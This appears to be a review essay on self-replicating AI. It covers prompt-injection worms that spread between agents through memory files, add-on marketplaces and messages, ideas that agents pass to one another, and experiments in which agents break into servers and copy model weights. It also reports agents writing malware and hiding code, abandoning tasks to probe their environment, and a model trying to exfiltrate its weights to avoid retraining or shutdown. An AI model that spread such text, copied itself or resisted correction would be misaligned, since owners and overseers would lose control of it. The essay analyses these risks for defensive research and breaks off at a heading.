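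The target was an email assistant that used retrieval-augmented generation. Before drafting a reply, it searched its owner's stored mail and put the most relevant messages into the model's input. The search therefore had to select the hostile message from the rest of the mailbox before that message could mislead the model. The researchers tested the worm on 2,000 messages from 20 employees (an average of 100 each) of Enron, an energy company whose internal email became public after it collapsed in 2001.

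Using real emails from Enron made that search more realistic. But Enron's staff had written them more than twenty years earlier, so the experiment couldn't show how people would react to a strange passage at the bottom of a colleague's email.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentWorm* that Morris II affected what an assistant wrote but did not take control of the assistant, and that it stopped spreading once the search returned other messages.

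Later in 2024, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* moved the idea from email to teams of agents, in which one agent's output is another's input. Most agents in such a team never read anything from outside, a point Papadopoulos and colleagues also make about companies that divide a large project among many agents. An attacker can directly reach only the few agents that read outside text, but text that copies itself can spread from them to the others, which may have more access and responsibility.

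### AgentWorm on OpenClaw

Zhang and colleagues, who first called their worm ClawWorm, tested it on unmodified copies of OpenClaw. All the agents ran on one machine isolated from the internet, and a relay passed messages between them in place of the usual chat services.

Each trial began with one agent that the researchers had already affected and one clean agent. They counted a trial as a success only if the clean agent wrote the text into the file that holds its standing rules, carried out a harmful extra task after a restart, and included the text in its answer to a later, ordinary message. The researchers ran each of the 45 combinations of three delivery methods, three extra tasks and five models 50 times. Of these 2,250 trials, 63 percent succeeded.

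The rate varied widely by model. It was 84 percent for agents running on MiniMax-M2.5, 78 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2, 56 percent for both GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super, and 40 percent for Kimi-K2.5. The failures with MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 came mostly from mechanical errors in handling the model's output rather than from refusals.

These figures understate how often the text was passed on, because they count only trials in which the agent also carried out the harmful task. Kimi agents wrote the text into their rules in 65 percent of trials and passed it on in 55 percent, but they ran the task in only 48 percent. Some agents therefore refused the task but still spread the text. Zhang and colleagues call these agents "asymptomatic carriers", and an owner who watches only for damage would have no reason to inspect them.

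In some cases, the delivery method mattered more than the model. Delivery through the marketplace where OpenClaw users share add-ons succeeded in 82 percent of trials, compared with 51 and 55 percent for the other two methods. Those two were fairly ineffective against GLM-5, but marketplace delivery succeeded against it 90 percent of the time. However, the researchers set up the add-on packages themselves, so the trials didn't test whether a marketplace would have caught them first.

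Zhang and colleagues also conclude that success doesn't depend on what the extra task is, but for more cautious models it seems to. When one agent sent the text directly to another, GLM-5's success rate was 62 percent with one task and 16 percent with another. The averages across models for the three tasks, 69, 62 and 57 percent, roughly fit the paper's conclusion, but they are closer together because MiniMax accepted nearly everything.

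In a separate set of 90 trials, the researchers restarted each affected agent five times. The text remained in the agent's rules after every restart, and no agent removed it on its own.

### How the text fades along a chain

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the copy works as well as the original, which a success rate for one hop doesn't measure. They started 90 chains, 30 for each way of delivering the text, and let each run for up to five hops.

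In two of the three versions, each agent passes on a pointer to a stored copy, so the tenth agent would receive the same text as the first. These chains averaged 4.1 and 4.8 hops. In the remaining version, each agent's model has to write the text out again, and those chains averaged 3.0 hops. As the text was recopied, an order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a colleague, and the instructions about what to change became vaguer.

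The average success rate per hop was 96 percent for the best stored version and 74 percent for the rewritten one. If those rates held at every hop, about 82 percent of chains using the best stored version would complete five hops, compared with about 22 percent of chains using the rewritten one.

Rewriting does help an attacker in one way, because every copy is slightly different and a filter that searches for an exact string will miss most of them.

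The chain experiments probably show the worm's best-case performance. Zhang and colleagues use MiniMax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five models, by default, and a chain of identical agents contains none that are more resistant.

### Spread between different harnesses

Self-replicating text can work on agents other than OpenClaw, so its spread is not necessarily limited to OpenClaw's users. Zhang and colleagues adapted AgentWorm to Hermes Agent, which Nous Research developed independently of OpenClaw. The adapted version succeeded in 57 percent of 60 trials, compared with 91 percent for the closest equivalent on OpenClaw. The rate was lower partly because Hermes reads the full contents of an add-on only when the agent asks for them, so text in an add-on can go unread and have no effect.

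An attack that has to be adapted for each harness can't spread between them by itself. In May 2026, Zha and Wang reported a text that made three hops across three open-source harnesses without being adapted to any of them, and without human action after the first message. They don't name the harnesses because the developers were still working on fixes.

Zha and Wang first searched the source code automatically for places where an agent can store text that later returns to the model's input. They found 31, with between 8 and 12 in each harness. In 26 of them, the text returns in the part of the input that normally holds the user's requests, and in the other 5 it returns among the standing instructions. Models complied more often in the first case, and they think this is because a model treats text there as a direct command.

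The size of the difference is unclear, because the paper describes compliance only as "High" in one case and "Lower" in the other and leaves detailed measurements to a later version. Compliance in the "Lower" case may not be low, since AgentWorm wrote itself into OpenClaw's standing instructions and succeeded in most trials.

Zha and Wang also looked for wording that would keep its effect when agents summarise or paraphrase it. An author who plans in this way for the fading that Zhang and colleagues observed can expect longer chains, but how much longer has not yet been measured.

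The results of the two studies are hard to blame on one badly designed product. The harnesses have different code, but each stores text, loads it again later, and gives the model wide discretion over what to do with it.

### Ideas that agents pass on

AgentWorm's text contains instructions for an agent to change its files. In August 2026, Papadopoulos and colleagues at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the Swiss university EPFL asked whether agents would also spread a belief. They call a belief or goal a mind virus if agents that adopt it behave in ways that lead others to adopt it too.

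In their main experiment, six agents share a software project and take tasks from a common queue. One starts with standing instructions that contain the idea and a drive to spread it, and it can only send messages. Each agent runs for 30 turns. Before the end, the agents learn that they are about to lose their working context and get one more turn to write in their memory files. A language model then scores each memory file from 0 to 3. The researchers count an agent as having adopted the idea only if its file scores 3, which means the file openly argues for the idea.

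The researchers tested four ideas: the welfare of whales, the welfare of AI systems, the global dominance of one country, and the dominance of AI over people. The first two were mostly benign. To find versions that would spread, the researchers had a language model rewrite a pool of candidates over several generations, and they scored each candidate by how many agents adopted it.

The benign ideas spread among agents running on nearly every model. The idea of AI dominance spread with DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest more capable models may resist harmful ideas better, though they acknowledge these models differ in other ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so safety training may explain its result at least as well as capability does.

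Adopting an idea could change what the agents did. In one run, Claude Haiku agents took up the cause of whales and began a project to preserve whale sounds. In another run, which involved the idea of AI dominance, agents abandoned their coding tasks and started probing the cloud environment they were running in.

Scoring memory files measures what an agent chose to keep, rather than what it said in conversation to be agreeable. But it can miss cases. DeepSeek agents didn't record the idea of AI welfare in their memory files, which the researchers attributed mainly to limited ability rather than resistance.

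The larger difficulty is counting hops. In the standard arrangement, the first agent can message all five of the others, so all five could adopt the idea without any of them passing it on. The transcripts show that some did pass it on, but the adoption rate alone can't establish how well the idea replicates.

A second arrangement deals with this. The first agent can reach only one other agent, which can reach the rest, so the idea has to make two hops. It got through in some trials, but adoption was low because it usually failed at the second hop.

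That failure may understate how far such ideas can spread. The researchers had selected the ideas in the standard arrangement, where persuading direct contacts was enough to score well, so an idea that also made its converts persuade others would have gained little. Selecting ideas over two or more hops might produce ones that travel further. Until someone tries that, the result mainly shows that an idea can persuade an agent without getting it to persuade others.

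Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a chain of agents that meet briefly, exchange messages and lose their context between sessions, so an idea survives only if an agent writes it into a file. Ideas spread in this setting too. Across the experiments, agents with no task or identity of their own were easier to convince than agents busy with a task. A short warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune.

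Whatever their subject, the versions that emerged from selection repeatedly featured consciousness, persistence and science-fiction role-play, and words such as "resonance" and "mirrors". The researchers don't think an idea needs this style to spread. They suggest that models may associate the style with ideas that spread, and so use it when asked to write something contagious. Since a language model wrote the variants, the style may reflect that model's tendencies as much as those of the readers.

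They conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. The evidence supports this better than a more alarming conclusion, because the ideas took effort to construct and often stopped working when the model or the arrangement of agents changed.

### OpenAI's finding during training

In the studies so far, researchers set out to build something that spreads, but OpenAI found its examples of self-copying text while using an automated attacker to make its own models more robust. *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduces the attacker, a model trained to find weaknesses in other models, and reports that OpenAI's earlier models were highly vulnerable to it.

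OpenAI published the finding on September 25, 2026, in a post called "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". According to the Chinese trade press report *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026), the finding emerged in June during the training of GPT-5.6. The attacking model had to find an injection that made the target carry out a task for the attacker. OpenAI added the requirement that the injection also make the target repeat it where others could see it. The simulated environments centred on tasks with connected services, such as email and calendars.

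The copying was therefore something OpenAI asked for. What the attacker discovered on its own was a way to achieve it.

*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes several of the published examples. An assistant answering an email included the injection in its reply. In other cases, one agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the text into a file, and another removed a security check from a software project. In a longer example, an agent on the workplace chat service Slack followed a series of messages away from its user's task and eventually reposted the injection. The target in the email and file examples was an internal model derived from GPT-5.4-mini. In the Slack example it was GPT-5.5, so the weakness wasn't limited to small models.

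In each published example, a single simulated agent reproduced the text. OpenAI didn't show a second agent reading the copy and passing it on. The examples therefore demonstrate three of the four steps in the cycle, and the ideas in *Mind Viruses* most often failed at the remaining step. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulated tools. It now includes self-replication among the attacks it trains new models to resist.

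Cross reports that OpenAI published the work because this kind of attack was new. The basic idea goes back at least to Morris II, but the use of an automated search to find working examples against a leading developer's models is newer, and it reduces the human skill needed. A handful of examples isn't enough to estimate how often the search succeeds, or how often a model would copy a text it came across in ordinary use.

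### From a copying rate to a reproduction number

In the simplest case, the reproduction number of a text is the number of agents that read it from one affected agent, multiplied by the share of them that copy it. Suppose each affected agent's messages reach 20 others, and 10 percent of those copy the text. The reproduction number is 20 × 0.10 = 2. One case leads to 2, then 4, then 8, and the tenth hop alone adds 1,024. If the messages reach only 5 agents, the reproduction number is 0.5 and each hop adds half as many cases as the one before, even though each agent that reads the text is just as likely to copy it. A laboratory can measure the 10 percent by testing agents one at a time, but the number of readers depends on how people use their agents.

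Zhang and colleagues assumed five contacts, which they call a conservative choice. They multiplied five by MiniMax's success rate to get 5 × 0.84 = 4.2, and by Kimi's to get 5 × 0.40 = 2.0. The success rates depend on what counts as a contact. In their trials, an affected agent could make three attempts to convince the other, each lasting up to eight turns of conversation. The table shows how much the result changes with the rate used, and its last column multiplies the lowest and highest rates in each row by five.

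| Model | Full success, first attempt | Full success, up to three attempts | Passed the text on | New cases from five contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% | 3.1 to 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 89% | 2.7 to 4.5 |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 63% | 2.4 to 3.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 64% | 2.3 to 3.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 55% | 1.1 to 2.8 |

Every figure is above one with five contacts, but with four, Kimi's lowest figure would fall to 0.88 and the text would die out.

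The 4.2 is also a rate per round of contact, not a total. In Zhang and colleagues' model, affected agents stay affected for many rounds, so the figure that determines whether the text keeps spreading is higher, between 21 and 32. That range makes sense if an agent meets new agents every round. If it keeps talking to the same five, it can never affect more than five. If those five also talk only within the group, the text stops spreading once it has reached all of them.

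Some agents may have no contacts of this kind. Zha and Wang note that personal-agent harnesses often treat every message as coming from one trusted owner. The danger arises when people put such an agent into a group channel, where it reads what strangers and other agents write. The share of agents in group channels may well matter more than the difference between MiniMax and Kimi.

### Mixed populations

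Most of these experiments use the same model for every agent, whereas a real group would contain several models with different permissions. Testing each type of agent separately can miss a text that spreads only when the types are mixed. Matsuoka (2026) gives a worked example with two types of agent in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The reproduction number within each type is below one, but the number for the mixed population is 1.092, so the text keeps spreading.

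Suppose each affected email assistant affects an average of 0.5 other email assistants and 0.6 coding agents, and each affected coding agent affects an average of 0.5 other coding agents and 0.6 email assistants. If the text spread only within one type, it would soon disappear, because each affected agent would affect only 0.5 others. When it also spreads between types, each affected agent affects an average of 1.1 others, so the text can keep spreading.

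When the rates are less symmetrical, one can't just add them up. Matsuoka puts all the rates within and between types into a matrix and calculates its spectral radius, the factor by which cases grow per hop once the mix of types has settled. His inputs are invented, so 1.092 isn't an estimate for any real system. The example shows that researchers also need to measure the rates between types, and experiments so far have measured very few of them.

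Mixing models can also slow a text's spread. If the only link between two groups is an agent running on a resistant model, the text has to pass through that agent to reach the second group, much as the ideas in *Mind Viruses* had to pass through one agent in the two-hop arrangement.

### People who respond

Zhang and colleagues included some clean-up in their projection for 40,000 OpenClaw agents. If owners clean 5 percent of affected agents in each round of contact, the share of agents affected settles at 95 to 97 percent. If they clean half, it settles at 37 to 58 percent. From this, Zhang and colleagues conclude that cleaning up more often can't prevent the worm from taking hold across the population.

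Their own formula doesn't quite support that. It implies that the text dies out among Kimi agents if owners clean more than about 67 percent in each round, and among MiniMax agents if they clean more than about 81 percent. Nobody could clean that many by hand if a round of messages took a minute, but it might be feasible if a round took a day.

A more questionable assumption is that the same text can reinfect a cleaned agent in the next round. Owners who have just found hostile instructions in their agent's files would probably change something, and providers might start filtering the text. The clean-up rate in the model also stays constant as cases multiply, although people usually respond more strongly to larger outbreaks.

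Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread and lower success rates outside the laboratory. In a busy channel, other messages make the hostile text less prominent in the model's input. A person may notice one agent asking another to change its settings. Chat services limit message length and remove some messages, and some owners change the default configuration. No one has yet quantified these effects. For Kimi on a first attempt, five contacts give a figure of 1.1, so a reduction of a tenth would be enough to stop the spread. For MiniMax, it would take a reduction of more than two-thirds.

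## Laboratory experiments with models that copy weights

Copying weights takes more steps than passing on a prompt. An agent has to get control of another machine, move the model's files there, install the software that runs them and start a working copy. Since late 2024, researchers have shown agents doing each of these steps, and in 2026 they showed agents doing all of them in a chain across several machines. Every experiment made at least one step easier than it would be outside the laboratory, and the meaning of the results depends heavily on which step that was.

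### Copying to a machine that is already open

The first experiments tested whether models could copy themselves without having to break into another computer. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, reported that two AI systems could replicate without human help. The "red line" is a limit that, according to several international statements on AI safety, developers should not let their systems cross.

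Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, extended the test to 32 systems, each combining an open-weight model with the same agent software. They defined self-replication as creating a separate, running copy with the same functions on a device the system can already access. They used open-weight models because a copied agent that calls a company's model stops working when the company switches that model off.

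The target was a container, a lightweight kind of virtual machine, on a physical server. It had only basic software, so the agent had to work out what was missing and install it. The researchers told each agent to replicate itself but not how to do it. Each agent had ten trials, and the researchers reset the environment before each one. They counted a trial as a success only if both the model and the agent software were running on the target and answering requests.

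Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded. The smallest used a model with 14 billion parameters, which can run on a personal computer. Pan and colleagues report that success rose with size, from 10 percent at 14 billion parameters to 70 percent at 123 billion. However, this comparison mixes model families, since the only 123-billion-parameter models came from Mistral, which had no 14-billion-parameter model in the test. Air and colleagues cite a 70 percent success rate in the Fudan work for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the same rate as at 123 billion with about a quarter of the parameters.

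Each system also had only ten trials. A system with a true success rate of 10 percent would fail all ten about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10), so some of the 21 systems that never succeeded may have had the ability.

The successful models ranked well below the best models from OpenAI and Google, which those companies had rated as low risk after testing separate replication skills. The results probably differ because Pan and colleagues set an easier task, though they argue that it covers the same skills. Language models are good at moving files and installing software from a command line, and these agents didn't have to pay for a server or break into one.

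Pan and colleagues also tested three harder scenarios. In one, the target lacked software, disk space and normal network access. In another, they told the agent to avoid being shut down. In the third, an agent working on an unrelated task came across signs that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself without being asked. They found successful runs in all three, which shows that such behaviour can occur but not how often it does.

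### Adding the break-in

In the Palisade study, published in May 2026, the agent had to break into the target before copying the model. Each run used two containers. One held the agent and the model's files, and the other ran a small web application in which Air and colleagues had planted a single weakness. They built four applications, each with a different common, easily exploited weakness and no defensive software. In the prompt, they named the target and told the agent to get in and install a copy of the model and its harness. The agent had to find the weakness itself and decide how to move the files.

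The researchers tracked eight milestones. The agent had to find the application, obtain login details, log in and gain full control of the machine. It then had to locate the model's files, copy them across, start the software that serves the model and get an answer from the new copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered, whether or not it could then attack another machine. The table gives the results against the first target.

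| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, refusals excluded | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
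| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Air and colleagues quote the rates that exclude refusals. These rates are useful for measuring capability, because anyone who wants a replicator can remove an open-weight model's safety training, but they are less useful for predicting what an unmodified copy would do. Refusal rates also varied erratically from hop to hop. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62 percent of the time at the first hop, never in 114 runs at the second, and 78 percent of the time at the third.

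The smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded more often than Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (33 percent against 19 percent), but each model had fewer than 50 usable runs, so the difference could easily be chance. More importantly, Qwen3.6-27B needs only one data-centre GPU, while the larger model ran on two.

Most of the failed runs failed after the agent had broken in. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the target in 30 of 47 runs, but only 9 of those ended with a working copy. The most common failure after the break-in was at the handover to a second agent, which was supposed to do the copying but started in only 15 of the 30 runs. Whenever the weights arrived, the copy worked. Air and colleagues attribute most of the failures after the handover to transfers that timed out and agents that filled the model's context window. Better software around the model might fix both problems.

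Claude's improvement at self-replication came entirely after the break-in. Opus 4 gained full control in all 36 of its runs, but it copied the weights in only 8 and got a working copy in 2, or 6 percent of runs. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, gained control in 35 of 36 runs, copied the weights in all 35 and got a working copy in 29, or 81 percent of runs. The targets were so easy that Opus 4 already broke in every time, so these figures can't show how much better Claude became at hacking over the same period.

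### What the Claude and GPT agents copied

The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so Air and colleagues had them install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead of copying themselves. Opus 4.6 broke into a simple target and installed the Qwen model there in 81 percent of attempts.

Air and colleagues included these models to estimate what open-weight models might do once they become as capable. This is a reasonable use of the result, though the test conditions were not quite the same. A single agent did the whole job in the Claude and GPT runs, but the Qwen runs split it between two agents because one would have run out of room. The handover between them caused the largest loss for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, so part of its gap with Opus 4.6 may come from splitting the job rather than from the model itself.

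Claude would also carry out only the first hop of a chain it started. The new machine would run Qwen, which would have to carry out the next break-in. If Qwen then succeeded at the rates Palisade measured for the second and third hops, 9 and 6 percent, the chance of completing three hops would be 0.81 × 0.09 × 0.06, or less than 0.5 percent.

### Three hops

Air and colleagues measured later hops by saving the exact state of a machine after a successful replication and starting many runs from it against a new target. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 9 of 47 runs at the first hop (19 percent), 10 of 114 at the second (9 percent) and 6 of 94 at the third (6 percent).

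If each copy gets one attempt, the chance of completing all three hops is 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or about one in a thousand. If refusals count as failures, the success rates for the first and third hops fall to 7 and 1.4 percent, and the chance of completing all three falls to about one in 11,000. In most of these runs, the researchers' software started the next agent. In a variant where the agent also had to start the next one, 2 of 32 runs succeeded at the first hop.

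Air and colleagues conclude that the copies mostly kept the original's abilities, despite the falling rates. The share of runs that gained full control of the target rose from 64 percent at the first hop to 94 and 96 percent at the next two. The runs failed later, while moving the weights and starting the model, and the target was different at each hop.

The one-in-a-thousand figure also depends heavily on the limit of one attempt. If each copy could try ten times and the attempts were independent, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 88 percent at the first hop, 60 percent at the second and 48 percent at the third. The chance of completing the chain would then be about one in four. A low success rate therefore protects a network only if someone intervenes between attempts. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, though, since an agent may repeat the same mistake and a failed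 attempt may alert the machine's owner.

At a 6 percent success rate, with one attempt per machine, a copy would need to reach about 16 suitable targets to produce an average of one new copy, which is a reproduction number of one. A suitable target is a server with the right GPUs and a weakness as simple as those in the study.

Palisade also ran a continuous chain, using Qwen3.6-27B on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave one prompt to the agent on the first machine and left it alone. Each copy broke into the next machine through a different weakness, installed the model, passed on the prompt and started its successor. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped the experiment with the last copy still working.

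This success doesn't contradict the one-in-a-thousand estimate, which is for a different model. If Qwen3.6-27B's 33 percent success rate at the first hop also held at the second and third, it would complete such a chain about once in 27 attempts. That figure is a guess, because Palisade has published no second- and third-hop rates for the model. One completed chain shows that this is possible but gives very little idea of how often it would happen. The researchers had also set up each machine so that the target's name led to the next one in line, so no copy had to search for a target.

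### A worm whose copies share a model

The worm that Guan and colleagues described in June 2026 had to explore the network it was on. The team, based mainly at the University of Toronto, released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices, all with weaknesses common in company networks. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, with no human help.

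In an average run the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network. It reached about five generations on average and seven at most.

The worm installed itself on 88 percent of the machines it took over (20.4 of 23.1), while Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did so on only 30 percent in the first hop of the Palisade study. Much of the difference must come from what each had to install. In the Palisade runs, each target had to receive and run Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's 119 gigabytes of weights. Most machines on the Toronto network received only the agent software and used a model running on other, stronger hardware. The Toronto result is therefore strong evidence that AI agents can spread through a varied network, but weaker evidence about copying weights.

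The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU. Researchers had previously dismissed such models as too weak for this work because they lose track of long tasks and make coding errors. Guan and colleagues think the models mainly lack knowledge, and can reason well enough if given the right facts. The group's harness divides the job into phases and supplies technical information when the model needs it. Palisade got working copies even with general-purpose harnesses, so its results probably understate what its models could do with specialised ones.

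The worm also exploited three flaws that became public in 2026, after its model's training had ended, by reading the published advisories. WannaCry used a flaw for which a patch had been available for months, but which many organisations still hadn't installed. A worm that can act within days of an announcement leaves organisations much less time to install patches.

Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding and built in features to contain it, so a criminal's version might be harder to detect than theirs was on the test network. But the researchers had also planted the weaknesses in that network, and a real one may have fewer.

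### Spreading to cheap devices

In Anthropic's October 2026 report, Zhou and Freeman ran three separate tests of whether weight exfiltration could work as a route to self-propagation without data-centre GPUs. Some press coverage conflated the tests.

In the first, an agent running on Qwen3.5-9B had to get another small model, Llama3.1-8B, working on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types. The hardware went beyond household gadgets to include Macs and a computer with a powerful gaming GPU, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The agent did better with notes from earlier attempts, but advice from Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, made no measurable difference, according to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026). This fits Guan and colleagues' view that small models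 lack particular facts more than reasoning, since notes about previous failures contain facts that a general adviser may not know.

The second test covered only hardware, and the researchers set it up themselves instead of having an agent do it. They bought 15 Android TV boxes at about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, across them. The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes.

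Only the third test involved spreading. Eight cloud machines behind a firewall imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2 got a model running on all eight in four of five trials and on seven in the fifth. It installed a model with 8 billion parameters rather than a copy of itself, and GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains. The test did not establish whether the smaller model could have directed the next round.

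Zhou and Freeman acknowledge, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). They also call the result an upper bound, because the devices accepted connections without a login.

So far, only models too large for the devices can direct the process reliably. Saxton describes a small test at home, in which a 1-billion-parameter model ran comfortably on a cheap computer with 4 gigabytes of memory that also controls the house lights. Asked to operate only three listed devices, the model produced a correct command for the kitchen light, then an equally confident one for a garage light that wasn't on the list. The 4-billion-parameter version needed more memory than the computer had free. Six prompts in one evening are weak evidence, but the mistake is typical of those that break long tasks, and an agent that makes one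 like it every few steps won't complete an installation.

Slow speed is another obstacle. Red Code reports Anthropic's estimates that preparing devices would take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with the Gemma model. At 0.39 tokens per second, a model could write 100,000 to 210,000 tokens in 71 to 150 hours. Most of the delay probably comes from the model's slow writing, since even a slow home connection can upload a 9-billion-parameter model in about four hours. Defenders would have days to notice each hop, compared with less than an hour in Palisade's chain.

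Even millions of hijacked home devices would provide little computing power. 华尔街见闻 repeats a calculation from the report based on Kimwolf, a network of more than 2 million hijacked devices, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. At 15 devices per copy, the network could run about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model, but their combined output would only match that of about 40 H100s, the data-centre GPU that Palisade used for its larger Qwen model. Someone who wanted computing power could rent those GPUs. The advantage of the devices is that they are scattered through people's homes and can't be switched off from one central point.

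### Easy targets and conspicuous traffic

Security specialists have mostly accepted these results but questioned how far they apply to real networks. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reprints a comment on the Palisade study by Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, who compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the research was valuable but expected the results to look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

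Air and colleagues concede most of this. Their targets had none of the usual defences and stored login details in places where real web applications rarely keep them. The agents also knew which machine to attack. The researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, exploitable servers with suitable GPUs.

They reply that the study's main contribution is what it shows about the steps after a break-in, and that AI's hacking abilities are improving independently. The first point is fair, and Opus 4.6's results support it, since it turned 29 of 35 break-ins (83 percent) into working copies. But a replicator also has to break in. If break-ins succeeded only 2 percent of the time on well-defended machines, an agent that matched Opus 4.6 on the later steps would produce a copy in 1.7 percent of attempts, and would need about 60 targets to average one new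 copy. The objection applies a little less to the Toronto experiment because its network was more varied, although its weaknesses were also planted.

Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* pointed out that the models are large and that copying them would cause suspicious traffic. Moving 119 gigabytes within an hour requires an average of at least 264 megabits per second, which would stand out on most office networks. Air and colleagues agree that detection is possible in principle, but reply that servers with GPUs routinely download large models, that their agents moved the files in several different ways, and that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while organisations take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion.

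The 10-day figure is less worrying than it seems because it covers intrusions in general, many of which involve far less data. The point about routine downloads is stronger, because a large model transfer looks most normal at the organisations with the most suitable hardware. The traffic objection also hardly applies to the weaker machines in the Toronto experiment, since they received no weights.

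In the same article, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, described the Palisade system as "more a worm with a planner attached". This is accurate, and it corrects any suggestion that the model wanted to survive. Network owners still have reason to worry, because planning lets such a worm deal with machines its maker has never seen.

Palisade's researchers argue that the trend matters more than the current limits. Besides the improvement in Claude, GPT rose from 0 to 33 percent between August 2025 and March 2026, and a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters rose from 0 to 13 percent in a single version update. The newest Claude and GPT models in the study date from February and March 2026, so today's models would probably do better. But the researchers measured all of this progress on the same easy target. The results show that agents are quickly getting better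 at installing models, but not how quickly they are improving against defended networks.

Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, made a larger claim in remarks that Futurism also reprints. He said the world was rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could exfiltrate its own weights and copy itself to thousands of computers. The study supports only the part about copying, and only for models that anyone can already download. None of its agents had to take weights that an owner was guarding.

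The October report drew sharper criticism. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, said that Anthropic had engineered the experiment to succeed and that it showed no self-replication. According to The Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology news site The Register raised similar objections, while Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the report as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

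Kurtzer is right under the strict definition of replication used by Pan and colleagues, which requires a separate copy with the same functions as the original. GLM-5.2 produced no such copy. Palisade's Claude and GPT runs also fail this definition, but its Qwen runs meet it, so the general claim that open-weight models can replicate doesn't depend on Anthropic's experiment. The forecast that small models will soon do the same on household devices does depend on it. Zhou and Freeman describe their date for that, the end of 2026, as a rough estimate.

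### Replication that nobody asked for

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers told the agents to replicate. In Anthropic's August 2026 test, however, the agents produced something self-replicating without being asked to, although it was not a copy of themselves. SecurityWeek reports that three instances of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, had to convert a shared program from Python into another programming language. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* adds that each agent had a different target language (Go, Rust or TypeScript) and didn't know the others existed.

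Each agent therefore found that something was interfering with its work. Within four hours the agents had written self-copying malware, disabled user accounts, stopped one another's processes and tried to hide their code. The malware contained no model, so unlike the Toronto worm, it couldn't have worked out how to attack an unfamiliar machine.

The test shows that agents can turn to destructive methods when a task brings them into conflict. It doesn't show that they tend to preserve or spread themselves, since a self-copying program was just a means of winning. Experiments that give a model a reason to copy its own weights provide better evidence on that question. In 2024 work cited by Air and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to exfiltrate its weights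 in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition.

The control figure suggests that the attempts depended on a situation the researchers had built to provoke them. The Fudan agent that copied itself after noticing a planned shutdown was also in a constructed situation, and it already had access to the machine it copied itself to.

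## Observation of deployed systems: what has and has not been seen

Outside the laboratory, there is more evidence of text spreading than of models copying their weights. People have passed persona prompts around by hand since 2025, and in July 2026 AI agents under test at OpenAI shared instructions and tools that nobody had asked them to share. Models also broke into other companies' computers several times in 2026. But a break-in is an early step in copying a model, and OpenAI and Anthropic describe only stolen data and credentials.

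### Personas that people pass on

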